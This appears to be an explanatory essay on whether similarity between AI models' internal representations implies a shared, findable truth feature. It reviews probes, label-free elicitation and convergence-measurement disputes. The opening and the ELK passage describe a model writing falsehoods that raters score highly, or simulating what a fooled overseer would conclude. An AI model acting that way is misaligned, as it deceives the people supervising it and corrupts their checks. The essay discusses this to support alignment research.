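# Does convergence between AI models show that truth is a natural abstraction?

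## The claim and its rival explanation

Developers rely largely on human judgement to train and check large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. People write example answers, rate the model's answers and mark its mistakes. This works only when they can tell right answers from wrong ones. When they can't, a model may learn to copy their errors or to write falsehoods that they rate highly. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the problem may get worse as models are used for more complex work.

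One possible solution is to look inside the model. If a model has learned more than its supervisors know, the numbers it computes while processing a statement may contain a signal of whether the statement is true, and researchers might find that signal without supplying any answers. But such a signal may not exist, or may not add much to the model's own answers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its title question with "Mostly Not".

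Separately trained models come to represent many things in similar ways, and the similarity tends to grow as the models become larger or more capable. The case for optimism starts from this growth, which is called convergence. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjectured that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and likened this to the view in philosophy that science converges on truth. Under the related natural abstraction hypothesis, the world is structured so that many different kinds of mind would learn to use certain summaries of it, such as the temperature of a gas. If the truth of a statement is a summary of that sort, any capable model should form it, and people would only have to find it in the model, without teaching it.

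### One false statement, seen from inside a model

The sentence "We only use 10% of our brain" is false. Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017), in *Dispelling the Myth*, asked 3,877 American volunteers about it in 2014 and 2015. Among them, 36% of the general public, 33% of educators and 14% of people who had taken many neuroscience courses believed it.

Chatbots were fairly good at judging such claims by early 2025. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, tested three chatbots on twenty myths about the brain and learning, including this one. Asked directly, the models got 26% to 27% wrong, while educators usually get 40% to 60% wrong. Moeller and Spitzer (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?*, use the 10% claim as their example of a myth that models identify when asked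 directly. The models did far worse when a question assumed the myth was true, as when a teacher asks for exercises to unlock the other 90%. A model's answer therefore depends on how the question is phrased, which is one reason to look for a more stable measure inside the model.

When a model processes the sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. This list, a vector **h**, is the model's representation of the sentence at that layer. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as the text's language or mood. Features often correspond to directions in the space of possible vectors. To measure a feature, a researcher picks a direction **w** and computes the dot product **w·h**, which is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent.

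A probe is a simple classifier that learns such a direction from examples. The researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs them through the model, records the activations and fits the **w** that best separates the true statements from the false ones. A direction that separates them well is called a truth direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used 800 true statements and 800 false ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that, after some preprocessing, sorted clear truths from clear falsehoods with 94% accuracy, using one middle layer of a small open model, Llama-3-8B.

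A score like that doesn't show what the direction tracks. "Paris is in France" is true, but people also believe it, and it is the kind of thing people write. A direction that tracked any of these properties would classify it correctly. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may track something like coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. Here, a *truth-like feature* means any internal feature that consistently behaves as truth would. "This is true" would be one, and so would "people hold this true", the *human-belief feature*.

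Probes of this kind need labels, meaning somebody has to know the answers already. Label-free methods try to do without, usually by looking for consistency. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows the model each claim twice, once with "Yes" attached and once with "No", and looks for a direction that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search over the labels themselves. They score a set of labels D by

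U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where P adds up the log-probability that the model gives each label when it sees all the others, I counts the contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two.

Neither method requires the feature it finds to be truth. Any feature with a clear yes-or-no form would qualify, including human belief, since someone who accepts the 10% claim will generally reject its denial. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency condition used in contrast-consistent search.

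A search without labels therefore picks among the candidates by salience, which is how strongly and simply the model represents each feature. When the wanted concept is salient, the search can work very well. Wen and colleagues had a model identify which of two blog posts was written by a man, and it reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. They then built a task in which the poem containing the word "sun" always counted as better, a preference no model could guess, and the same method did no better than chance.

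Canavan and colleagues tested how well methods for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones work when another feature is also salient. They took pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems and added an irrelevant feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. A different grammatical tense changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 2 percentage points, and extra punctuation changed it by less than 5. A note that some character agreed with the solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. I would not rely too heavily on this result, because the test covered one small model and one kind of problem.

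### Five links

The inference from convergence to a findable truth feature runs through five links, and one failure breaks it.

| Link | One way it fails | Step that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models converge | The similarity comes from shared design or from the choice of measure | Measuring whether models' representations converge |
| They converge on the structure of the world | They converge on the structure of human text | What the mathematics says models converge on; Checking whether shared training data explains the agreement |
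| The truth of statements is part of that structure | Models share topics and objects but have no common feature for truth | Whether truth meets the conditions for a natural abstraction; Testing whether different models share a truth feature |
| Truth is more salient than human belief | Predicting text rewards tracking what writers believe | Whether training on text favours truth or any consistent account |
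| So a label-free search finds truth | The search returns another truth-like feature, and nobody notices | Telling a model's own knowledge from its picture of human belief |

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.864 between networks with random, untrained weights and 0.612 between trained ones. The untrained networks have learned nothing about reality, so some of the measured similarity must come from the way engineers build networks.

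Two models can converge on how the world is structured without converging on what is true. Representational similarity measures how far they agree on which inputs are alike. Both might place "We only use 10% of our brain" next to "We use all of our brain", because both sentences concern brains and percentages. The models would then agree perfectly on how alike the sentences are, even if neither model distinguishes the false one from the true one.

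Moderate confidence in each link also does not justify much confidence in the whole chain. If, for illustration, each of the five links has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the chain holds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

### The rival explanation

Large language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of human writing. Tracking what an author believes helps a model predict how a passage continues. For example, a writer who accepts the claim that people use only 10% of their brains goes on to praise brain-training courses, while one who has read the debunkings goes on to mock them. This kind of tracking helps every model on almost every page. According to the rival explanation, the models therefore all form the same feature representing human belief. That feature would have the same properties that were supposed to point to truth. It would be shared because the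 text is shared, consistent because people who assert something mostly deny its opposite, and salient because so much of the text depends on it.

In its strongest form, the rival explanation is that the feature tracks what careful, well-edited writing treats as settled, rather than popular opinion. A model with that feature would reject the 10% claim because textbooks do. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, found that four models accepted 8% to 24% of fifty popular myths, against 63% and 51% in the human results they used for comparison. They point out that the models may simply have seen more text refuting the myths than supporting them, so the result is not clear evidence that the models track truth rather than belief.

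Results on autism fit that suspicion. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), models got 44.8% of answers wrong, compared with 36.2% for people. The models did better on the more technical myths and on those that the scientific literature had widely debunked. A model that repeats the written consensus would produce this pattern, because it would do well where somebody had written the correction down.

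There is also direct evidence that models represent human error. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) trained probes on six models to identify which of 23 types of misconception lay behind an answer. The probes were right 41% to 47% of the time, more than four times the accuracy of always guessing the most common type. In every model, probes could detect the misconception at an earlier layer than whether the answer was correct. The probes may have picked up surface features of the questions. Still, a model with such detailed information about what people get wrong could use it to form a human-belief feature.

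Other work traces the convergence to language. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that concepts sharing only a topic clustered robustly in three of four models, while true synonyms with different wording did so in only one. Words that often appear together in text would produce this result, though the paper doesn't settle whether that is the cause. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 58 models across three kinds of data and found that the convergence is towards language. It interprets language, rather than a generic structure of reality, as the attractor.

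The rival explanation is weaker than it looks because the world shapes what people write. People mostly believe that it rains in Bergen because it does. Training text also includes measurements, match results and program outputs, where the facts predict the next line better than anyone's opinion of them. A model might well form one feature for what is true and another for what people believe. Burns expects a capable model to have only a handful of truth-like features, which would leave few candidates to choose from.

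Choosing between the candidates is hard because they agree in nearly every case. *ELK prize results*, from a contest on getting models to report what they know, illustrates this with a diamond on a pedestal and two ways a model could answer questions about it. A "direct translator" reports what the model predicts has happened to the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the camera would conclude. Both say the diamond is there when it is there. Their answers differ only when the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, and then the person checking the answers is fooled too.

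### What convergence can do to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should shift the odds between two explanations. The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that convergence has a probability of 0.9 if models share a truth feature and 0.85 if they share only a human-belief feature. Observing convergence then multiplies the odds of the truth explanation by 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06. For someone who starts at even odds, the probability of that explanation rises from 50% to 51.4%. In this example, convergence provides almost no evidence for the truth explanation, because it is nearly as likely under the human-belief explanation.

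Ten such observations would raise the odds only to about 1.8 to 1, even if they were independent. Results from models with overlapping training text are not independent. Failing to find convergence would shift the odds more than finding it would, because the likelihood ratio would be 0.1/0.15, which cuts even odds to 0.67 to 1.

An observation, however striking, helps us choose between the two explanations only if it is more probable under one than the other. Suppose a feature shared by several models correctly marks a set of statements as true or false where human belief is wrong, and that this result has a probability of 0.6 under the truth explanation and 0.1 under the rival. One such result would move even odds to 6 to 1 in favor of the truth explanation, or a probability of about 86%.

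By that standard, the 10% claim is a poor test, though it illustrates the idea well. In the survey by Macdonald and colleagues, 64% of the general public rejected it, so a feature that tracked majority opinion would also mark it false. The claim that people learn better in their preferred "learning style" is a harder test, because 93% of the public accepted it, as did 76% of educators and 78% of those with many neuroscience courses. A feature that marks this claim false is not tracking the majority view in any of those groups, although it could still be tracking the research journals.

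Sturgeon and colleagues get further by comparing falsehoods that people of an earlier era accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with falsehoods on the same topics that those people would have rejected. The two sets differ in past belief but not in truth or present-day belief, since modern writing rejects both. Separating truth from the best current human opinion requires statements that the available writing gets wrong or does not cover, and that a later proof or measurement settles.

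## Measuring whether models' representations converge

The inference starts from the claim that separately trained models come to represent inputs in similar ways. Testing this takes care, because two models' activations don't line up number by number. The vision model DINOv2-base computes 768 numbers for an image, while the language model OpenLLaMA-3B computes 3,200 for each piece of text. Even when two models produce the same number of activations, the hundredth in one has no particular relation to the hundredth in the other.

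Researchers avoid this problem by comparing patterns of similarity. They run the same n inputs through each model and fill in an n-by-n table, called the model's kernel. Its entry K(i, j) is the dot product **h**ᵢ·**h**ⱼ of the model's representations of inputs i and j, which is higher when the model represents them as more alike. Kernels for the same inputs are the same size, even if one model's representations contain more numbers than the other's. The method also works across kinds of data, if input i is an image for one model and its caption for the other.

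Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, reduces two kernels to one score. It first subtracts the averages from each kernel (the centring), then treats each as one long list of n² numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CKA(K, L) = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖)

A score of 1 means that the centred kernels are identical up to a scale factor. Rotating a model's representations, or stretching them equally in all directions, leaves the score unchanged. CKA is a global measure because every pair of inputs affects the score, including unrelated pairs. Huh and colleagues doubt that this is always useful, because the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. Another global measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and correlates the two rankings.

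### Counting shared neighbours

A local measure looks only at which inputs lie closest together. For each input i, let N_A(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in model A, and N_B(i) the same for model B. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

m = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose that two models each place five words on a line. Model A separates words for animals from words for vehicles, while model B groups words for things found in a town and puts "wolf" far from them.

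| Word | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 of 2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | cat, wolf | cat, car | 1 of 2 |
| wolf | 3 | 12 | dog, cat | bus, car | 0 of 2 |
| car | 10 | 4 | bus, wolf | bus, dog | 1 of 2 |
| bus | 12 | 6 | car, wolf | car, dog | 1 of 2 |

With k = 2, the score is (½ + ½ + 0 + ½ + ½)/5 = 0.4. With k = 1, every word except "wolf" has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score is 0.8.

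Unrelated models would also share some neighbours by chance. Each of a word's k neighbours in A has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k neighbours in B, because a word can't be its own neighbour. For large n this is about k/n. In the example, chance is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2, so the two models score far above chance with one value of k and below it with the other. With k = 4, any two models would score 1. A neighbour score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing k and n.

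Model stitching tests whether one model could use another's representations, which none of these measures shows. A researcher takes the early layers of one model, adds a small connecting layer, and passes the result to the later layers of another model. If the combined model performs well, the two representations are compatible, apart from whatever changes the connecting layer makes. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together two image classifiers, one trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places, and the combination still worked well. But the researcher trains the connecting layer, so that layer may account for some of the performance. In a stricter test, the researcher fixes a very simple map between two models and then uses it to swap a single internal state from one into the other.

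### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap in both of their main experiments. In the first, they compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10, and grouped the models by how many of 19 other image tasks each could solve. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another than models that solved fewer. However, the groups may have differed in ways other than competence, because the set mixed 17 vision transformers with 61 networks of an older type, many of which had learned from synthetic images.

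The second experiment compared language models that saw 1,024 captions from Wikipedia with vision models that saw the matching images, again with k = 10. For each pair of models, the researchers computed the score for every combination of layers and kept the highest. This score was higher when the language model was better at predicting text, and also when the vision model was better.

The top score was 0.16 out of 1, about sixteen times the chance level, which is just under 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. A score of 0.16 means that, on average, fewer than two of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also among the nearest neighbours of its caption. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this indicates strong similarity plus noise or poor similarity with major differences still to explain. Some of the gap between 0.16 and 1 comes from the captions, which omit much of what is in a picture.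 In a separate test, more detailed captions gave higher scores.

The choice of measure also matters. The team first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They then switched to comparing nearest neighbours, and the trend became clearer as they reduced k, the number of neighbours compared. They report this openly and give a sensible reason for their choice. Still, because the trend depends on the measure, other groups need to check it, and several have done so in 2026.

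### Does the similarity survive correction for model size?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways bigger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

One is width, the number of values in each representation. If two models produce independent random vectors of widths d_A and d_B, the expected squared size of the measured covariance between them is d_A·d_B/(n − 1) rather than zero. The chance level of CKA therefore grows roughly with d/n. In the Wikipedia experiment, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. Larger models are usually wider, so their CKA scores would rise even if nothing else changed. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width.

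The other is depth. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 noisy scores will tend to be well above the average. Deeper models have more pairs, so their maximum is inflated more.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each one goes with a random image. They recompute every combination of layers, take the maximum again, and repeat this a few hundred times. The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of the resulting maxima (counting the real one), and the calibrated score is

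s_cal = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

For example, suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, which gives a calibrated score of 0.20. If a larger model has a raw score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65, its calibrated score is 0.14, which is lower than the small model's even though its raw score is higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that global convergence largely disappears after calibration, but local neighbourhoods do converge. The models' representations also matched on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

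Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself can remove a trend. The layer with the highest chance level sets the shuffled threshold for CKA, and it may not be the layer where the two models are most similar. If that layer's chance level grows faster than the real score, as in the invented example above, the trend vanishes or reverses. They measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families of models. Calibrating the maximum changed the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1 and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families.

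That is a good reason to treat global convergence as unresolved, as Shi and colleagues do, but it isn't much evidence that global convergence is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The trends can also depend on whether extreme activations are clipped before models are compared, as Huh and colleagues did. With clipping, the middle-layer trends for BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. So even the trend in neighbour overlap, the local measure that held up well under calibration, can reverse without clipping.

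The contrast between global and local measures may be misleading, because CKA also depends on the sizes of the similarities between inputs, while neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a global measure that ignores sizes. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap rose with model capability much as neighbour overlap did.

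They next gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the two models. Under a loose requirement, where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight by about 9%, the scores kept more than 80% of their value. Under a strict one, where a 1% difference reduces it by 63%, they kept only 5% to 6%. The trend with model capability flattened too, which is more informative than the drop in scores, since scores have to fall when the requirement tightens.

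You and colleagues conclude that the pattern of relations converges globally as well as locally, and that distances converge much less. The conclusion about distances fits what Gröger and colleagues found, but the evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared. Comparing trees therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The remaining links overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but their overlap showed no established trend with model size.

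*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests that models can share neighbours without sharing distances because they recognise the same attributes in an object but weight them differently. For example, two models might both recognise an animal, snow and a forest in a photograph, while one gives more weight to the animal and the other to the snow. Photographs with all three attributes would be neighbours in both models, but the distances would differ.

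They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones. If representations are noisier where there is less data, similarity measured on everyday material will overstate how much models agree on obscure claims, which are often the ones where a truth feature would be most useful.

### Coarse agreement and fine agreement

In a set of only 1,024 captioned images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. A vision model and a language model will then both pick it, even if they represent cars differently. With millions of images, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

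Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the 1,024 original image–caption pairs as queries and enlarging the set in which the models looked for neighbours. Between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million, and the single-neighbour score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When they instead used the nearest 1% of candidates, so that the number of neighbours grew with the set, the score was stable.

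A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for a set of that size, so the models' representations are still related. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap of about 1% points to partial, coarse agreement. They also replaced the original captions with detailed ones of around 500 words, which raised the scores but did not prevent the fall.

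Shi and colleagues argue that the fall comes at least partly from holding k fixed. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the closest 1%, whereas ten out of 15 million are the closest 0.00007%. The larger set therefore tests for much finer agreement, so a lower score on it doesn't contradict the original result. In their own test, the median ten-neighbour score of language–vision pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images.

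The two groups agree on most of the facts but differ on how to interpret a score that falls as the test requires finer distinctions. Comparisons between models of the same kind help with the interpretation. In the test by Shi and colleagues, each doubling of the set reduced the overlap by about 33% for language–vision pairs, 14% for pairs of vision models, and about 1% for pairs of small language models that differed only in their random starting point. Overlap due to chance alone would have halved with each doubling. Koepke and colleagues likewise found that the nearest-neighbour score between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the set grew to a million. Since some models agree on fine distinctions, the falling score between language and vision models reflects a real difference in how they organise detail, and not only the choice of k.

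In further tests on labelled photographs from ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues found that language and vision models differ mainly in the finer detail of their representations. Similarity between language and vision models was 83% to 92% of the similarity between vision models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the few largest directions of variation, but only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA, which ranks all distances. When they kept just the three largest directions in each model, the rank correlation was 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. Each model ordered the finer detail consistently, but the two orders didn't match.

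Coarse agreement isn't enough to show that models share a truth feature, because the distinction between a claim such as the 10% myth and its denial is a fine one.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether similarity keeps rising as language models improve. They repeated the original experiment with 55 language models, including recent ones, and ranked them by tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. The newer models' similarity to the vision model DINOv2 levelled out instead of following the line that fitted the older models. That line predicted the newer models' similarity scores less well than guessing their average would have. The old trend partly continued when the models were ranked by tests closer to plain text prediction. The levelling appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the team held the vision side fixed, and nobody has yet tested what happens when language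 and vision models improve together.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) favours local measures, on the grounds that global ones give the hypothesis limited support. Its score depends on how highly one model's nearest neighbours rank in the other's ordering. The score runs from 0 for perfect similarity to 1 for unrelated representations, so a lower score means more agreement, unlike the other measures in this section. The choice of measure can also change the result when both models are language models. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, the type of architecture predicted similarity under CKA better than the company or the origin of the training data did, but the results for neighbour overlap were inconclusive.

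### Swapping a state between language models

The strongest evidence for convergence among language models comes from *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2026), a Stanford study that tested whether one model can use another's internal state in place of its own. This test doesn't depend on a similarity score.

In their example, the receiving model completes the prompt "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The researchers run a second model, the donor, on a prompt about France and record its activation vector at the word "France". They convert this vector with a simple map and insert it into the receiving model at the word "Germany". The transfer has worked if the answer changes to "Paris".

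The map allows only a rotation and one overall change of scale:

ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

Here z_A is the donor's state, μ_A and μ_B are the average states in the donor and the receiver, R is the rotation (which may include a reflection and adjusts for different widths), and s is the scale. Cheng and colleagues computed R and s directly from fewer than 5,000 facts, without training either model. This map can't stretch one direction more than another, so it can work well only if the relevant parts of the two models' representations already have nearly the same shape.

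The study used 12 language models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, in 20 donor–receiver pairs, and 8,800 facts about things like capitals and authors. The team fitted the map on some subjects and tested it on others. The swap produced the donor's answer in a median of 41% of cases, ranging from 34% to 46% across pairs. Inserting the receiver's *own* state for "France" worked in 55% of cases, so the rotated state worked about three quarters as often. Random and shuffled rotations never worked in more than 2.2% of cases.

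More flexible maps rarely beat a rotation. A small trained network did better in only one of the 20 pairs and worse in eleven. Rotating from one model to a second and then to a third kept 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from the first to the third. A rotation using 256 dimensions per model kept 74% of the accuracy. These results are hard to explain unless the models share much of their geometry, at least for the entities in the test.

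The swap transfers *which entity is meant*. The early and middle layers of a language model build a kind of lookup key at the word "France", and the later layers use the key to retrieve "Paris". Cheng and colleagues moved the key, and the receiver retrieved the answer from its own weights. They also found that a rotated key could recover 18% of the facts a receiver had stored but failed to recall, which again suggests that these facts were already in the receiver.

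The experiment doesn't test whether the models share a representation of a statement being true. The procedure doesn't mark "The capital of France is Paris" as true or "The capital of France is Lyon" as false. If a receiver had wrongly learned that the capital was Lyon, a perfect key for France should retrieve Lyon. The main test couldn't include such a case, because the team used only facts that both models already recalled correctly. Moving a truth direction between models is a separate experiment.

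Trask (2026) takes a much stronger view in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, reading the Stanford result as showing that networks are "converging on the same neurons" and that companies are spending billions to train copies of nearly the same AI. Trask argues that this has consequences for training costs, copyright and safety, and that AI progress will probably level off once models run out of new concepts to learn.

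The Stanford result does not support such a broad reading. A rotation mixes individual neurons together, so needing one suggests that the neurons themselves are not the same. Trask writes of 99.99% of neurons being copies, but the swap worked in 41% of cases. The experiment also involved only language models, which learn from much the same text, whereas Huh and colleagues' hypothesis extends to models trained on different kinds of data. The critics mostly tested that wider claim, using images and captions. Both results can be true, since language models may share a detailed geometry for familiar entities while language and vision models agree only on broad categories.

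### Stating the degree of convergence

An assessor should therefore answer separately for pairs of language models and for pairs of a language model and a vision model, because the evidence so far supports very different answers for the two.

| Evidence | Source | Two language models | Language and vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same nearest neighbour | Koepke and colleagues | 0.59 to 0.62, in sets of up to 1 million | 0.058 in a set of 1,024; 0.001 in one of 15 million |
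| Rank correlation of all distances, with detailed captions | Koepke and colleagues | 0.92 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Fall in ten-neighbour overlap when the set doubles | Shi and colleagues | about 1% | about 33% |
| Success after swapping a state | Cheng and colleagues | 41%, against 55% for the model's own state | not tested |

The 0.59 to 0.62 comes from two sizes of the same language model, and the 1% comes from copies of a language model that differ only in their random seed, so both figures are at the upper end of what one should expect for models from unrelated developers. The rank correlations and the swap are better guides because they include models from different families.

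It seems fair to say that two language models represent familiar entities and descriptions very similarly, closely enough for one model to use another's states much of the time. These figures show that similarity is high, but convergence means that similarity increases. In the Stanford experiment, swaps from a model with 27 billion parameters into one with 8 billion succeeded 35% of the time, while swaps from one with 1.5 billion into one with 7 billion succeeded 43% of the time, so the result is not evidence that similarity grows with size. We would also expect high similarity between models with overlapping training text, whether or not they have recovered the structure of the world.

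Language models' representations agree with those of vision models well above chance on broad categories, but much less on detail. Among older models, the agreement on broad categories rose with capability, but it has levelled out on several tests that compare language models with a fixed vision model. It is unresolved whether the overall geometry of the representations converges.

Researchers who report a new similarity score should also report the number of neighbours, the size of the comparison set, and how they chose the layers and treated extreme activations. For comparison, they should give the scores for shuffled pairs, for untrained networks on the same inputs, and for two good models of the same kind, the last of which gives a realistic maximum. Untrained networks matter because shuffling accounts only for chance agreement, and two untrained networks may still agree because the inputs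 themselves resemble one another, for instance when two sentences share most of their words.

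## What the mathematics says models converge on

A similarity score measures how far two models agree, but not what they agree about. Huh and colleagues derive an answer for an idealised world, in which certain models end up with the same representation of how events occur together. They present this as one candidate among others, and Bangachev and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that there was still no consensus on what models converge to. But the derivation is precise enough to check whether the truth of a statement would be part of the shared representation.

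### From events to similarities

The idealised world is a sequence of separate events that follow some unknown probability distribution. Models receive only observations of these events, such as photographs or words. Each kind of observation corresponds one-to-one with the events, so every event produces exactly one photograph and every photograph comes from exactly one event.

Some events tend to occur close together in time. Let P(a, b) be the probability that two observations from the same short window are a and b, and let P(a) be the overall probability of a.

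A contrastive model learns from pairs of observations. Positive pairs come from the same window, while the two halves of a negative pair come from independent draws. The model has to tell positive from negative pairs using only the dot product of its two representations, f(a)·f(b). A positive pair consists of a and b with probability P(a, b), and a negative pair does so with probability P(a)·P(b). By Bayes' rule, the best possible score for the pair is

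f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + c

where the constant c depends on the share of positive pairs. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of a and b. It is positive when they occur together more often than chance would produce, and negative when they occur together less often. A model that reaches this optimum therefore has a kernel equal to PMI, apart from the constant.

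Here is a world with three events and invented probabilities:

| P(a, b) | fire | smoke | snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| smoke | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| snow | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The PMI of fire and smoke is ln(0.12 / (0.30 × 0.30)), or about 0.29. For fire and snow it is ln(0.03 / (0.30 × 0.40)), or about −1.39. If 73% of the training pairs are positive, c is 1, and the similarities must be 1.29 and −0.39. The vectors (1.18, 0.33, 0) for fire, (1.18, −0.33, 0) for smoke and (−0.33, 0, 1.28) for snow reproduce these values and the rest of the table to within rounding. Some tables have no such solution, but Huh and colleagues prove that one exists if the world is smooth enough, under a condition they call somewhat strict.

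Each event has exactly one photograph and one word, so a table for photographs would contain the same numbers as a table for words. A vision model and a language model that both reach the optimum would have the same kernel, up to a constant, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

If two models had equal kernels, both their distances and their neighbours would match. In real models, the distances match much less than the neighbours do. You et al. found the same gap when they approximated distances along the curved surface on which the representations lie.

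### Colours as a test case

Huh and colleagues illustrate the derivation with colours. For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart, computed the PMI of each pair of colours, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with higher PMI were closer together. For text, they put 20 colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red", ran them through two language models, and arranged the words by the distances between their representations. After being rotated, scaled and flipped, the layouts roughly matched each other and a standard map of how people perceive colour.

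This is suggestive, but it tests parts of the derivation separately. The image layout came directly from the PMI table rather than from a trained vision model, and the text layouts came from trained models with no PMI table involved.

Text also isn't a one-to-one record of colours. People rarely mention that a banana is yellow, because everyone knows it. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text mentions an object's colour less often when the object has one typical colour than when it comes in several. A model that merely copied how often text mentions each colour would get typical colours wrong. Yet *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that large models such as GPT-3 matched human judgements of typical colour better than smaller models did. Large models can evidently recover some facts that these frequencies distort.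 But what people believe about typical colours is almost always true, so this success doesn't favour either explanation.

### Where the derivation stops applying to truth

The table's probabilities could instead describe how often three claims appear near each other in text, with "fire" replaced by "We only use 10% of our brain", "smoke" by "Brain training unlocks the other 90%", and "snow" by "We use all of our brain". Because the probabilities are the same, so are the PMI values and the vectors. The myth is still close to the claim that depends on it and far from the correction, and nothing in the table indicates which of the three is true.

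If the table also included brain scans and textbook passages, true claims might co-occur with other things in a recognisable pattern. But the derivation does not establish that they would.

The assumption of a one-to-one link between observations and events fails. A photograph of a fire comes from a fire, but the sentence "people use only 10% of their brains" doesn't come from an event in which they do. Huh and colleagues accept that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. Their counterexample is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no image can convey. They suggest that in such cases, the information shared by two models' inputs limits how closely the models will match.

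In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that newer language models continue to become more similar to vision models, as long as the captions are clean and informative. This suggests that poor captions caused at least part of the levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues reported. Even so, language and vision models remained much less similar to each other than models of the same kind are.

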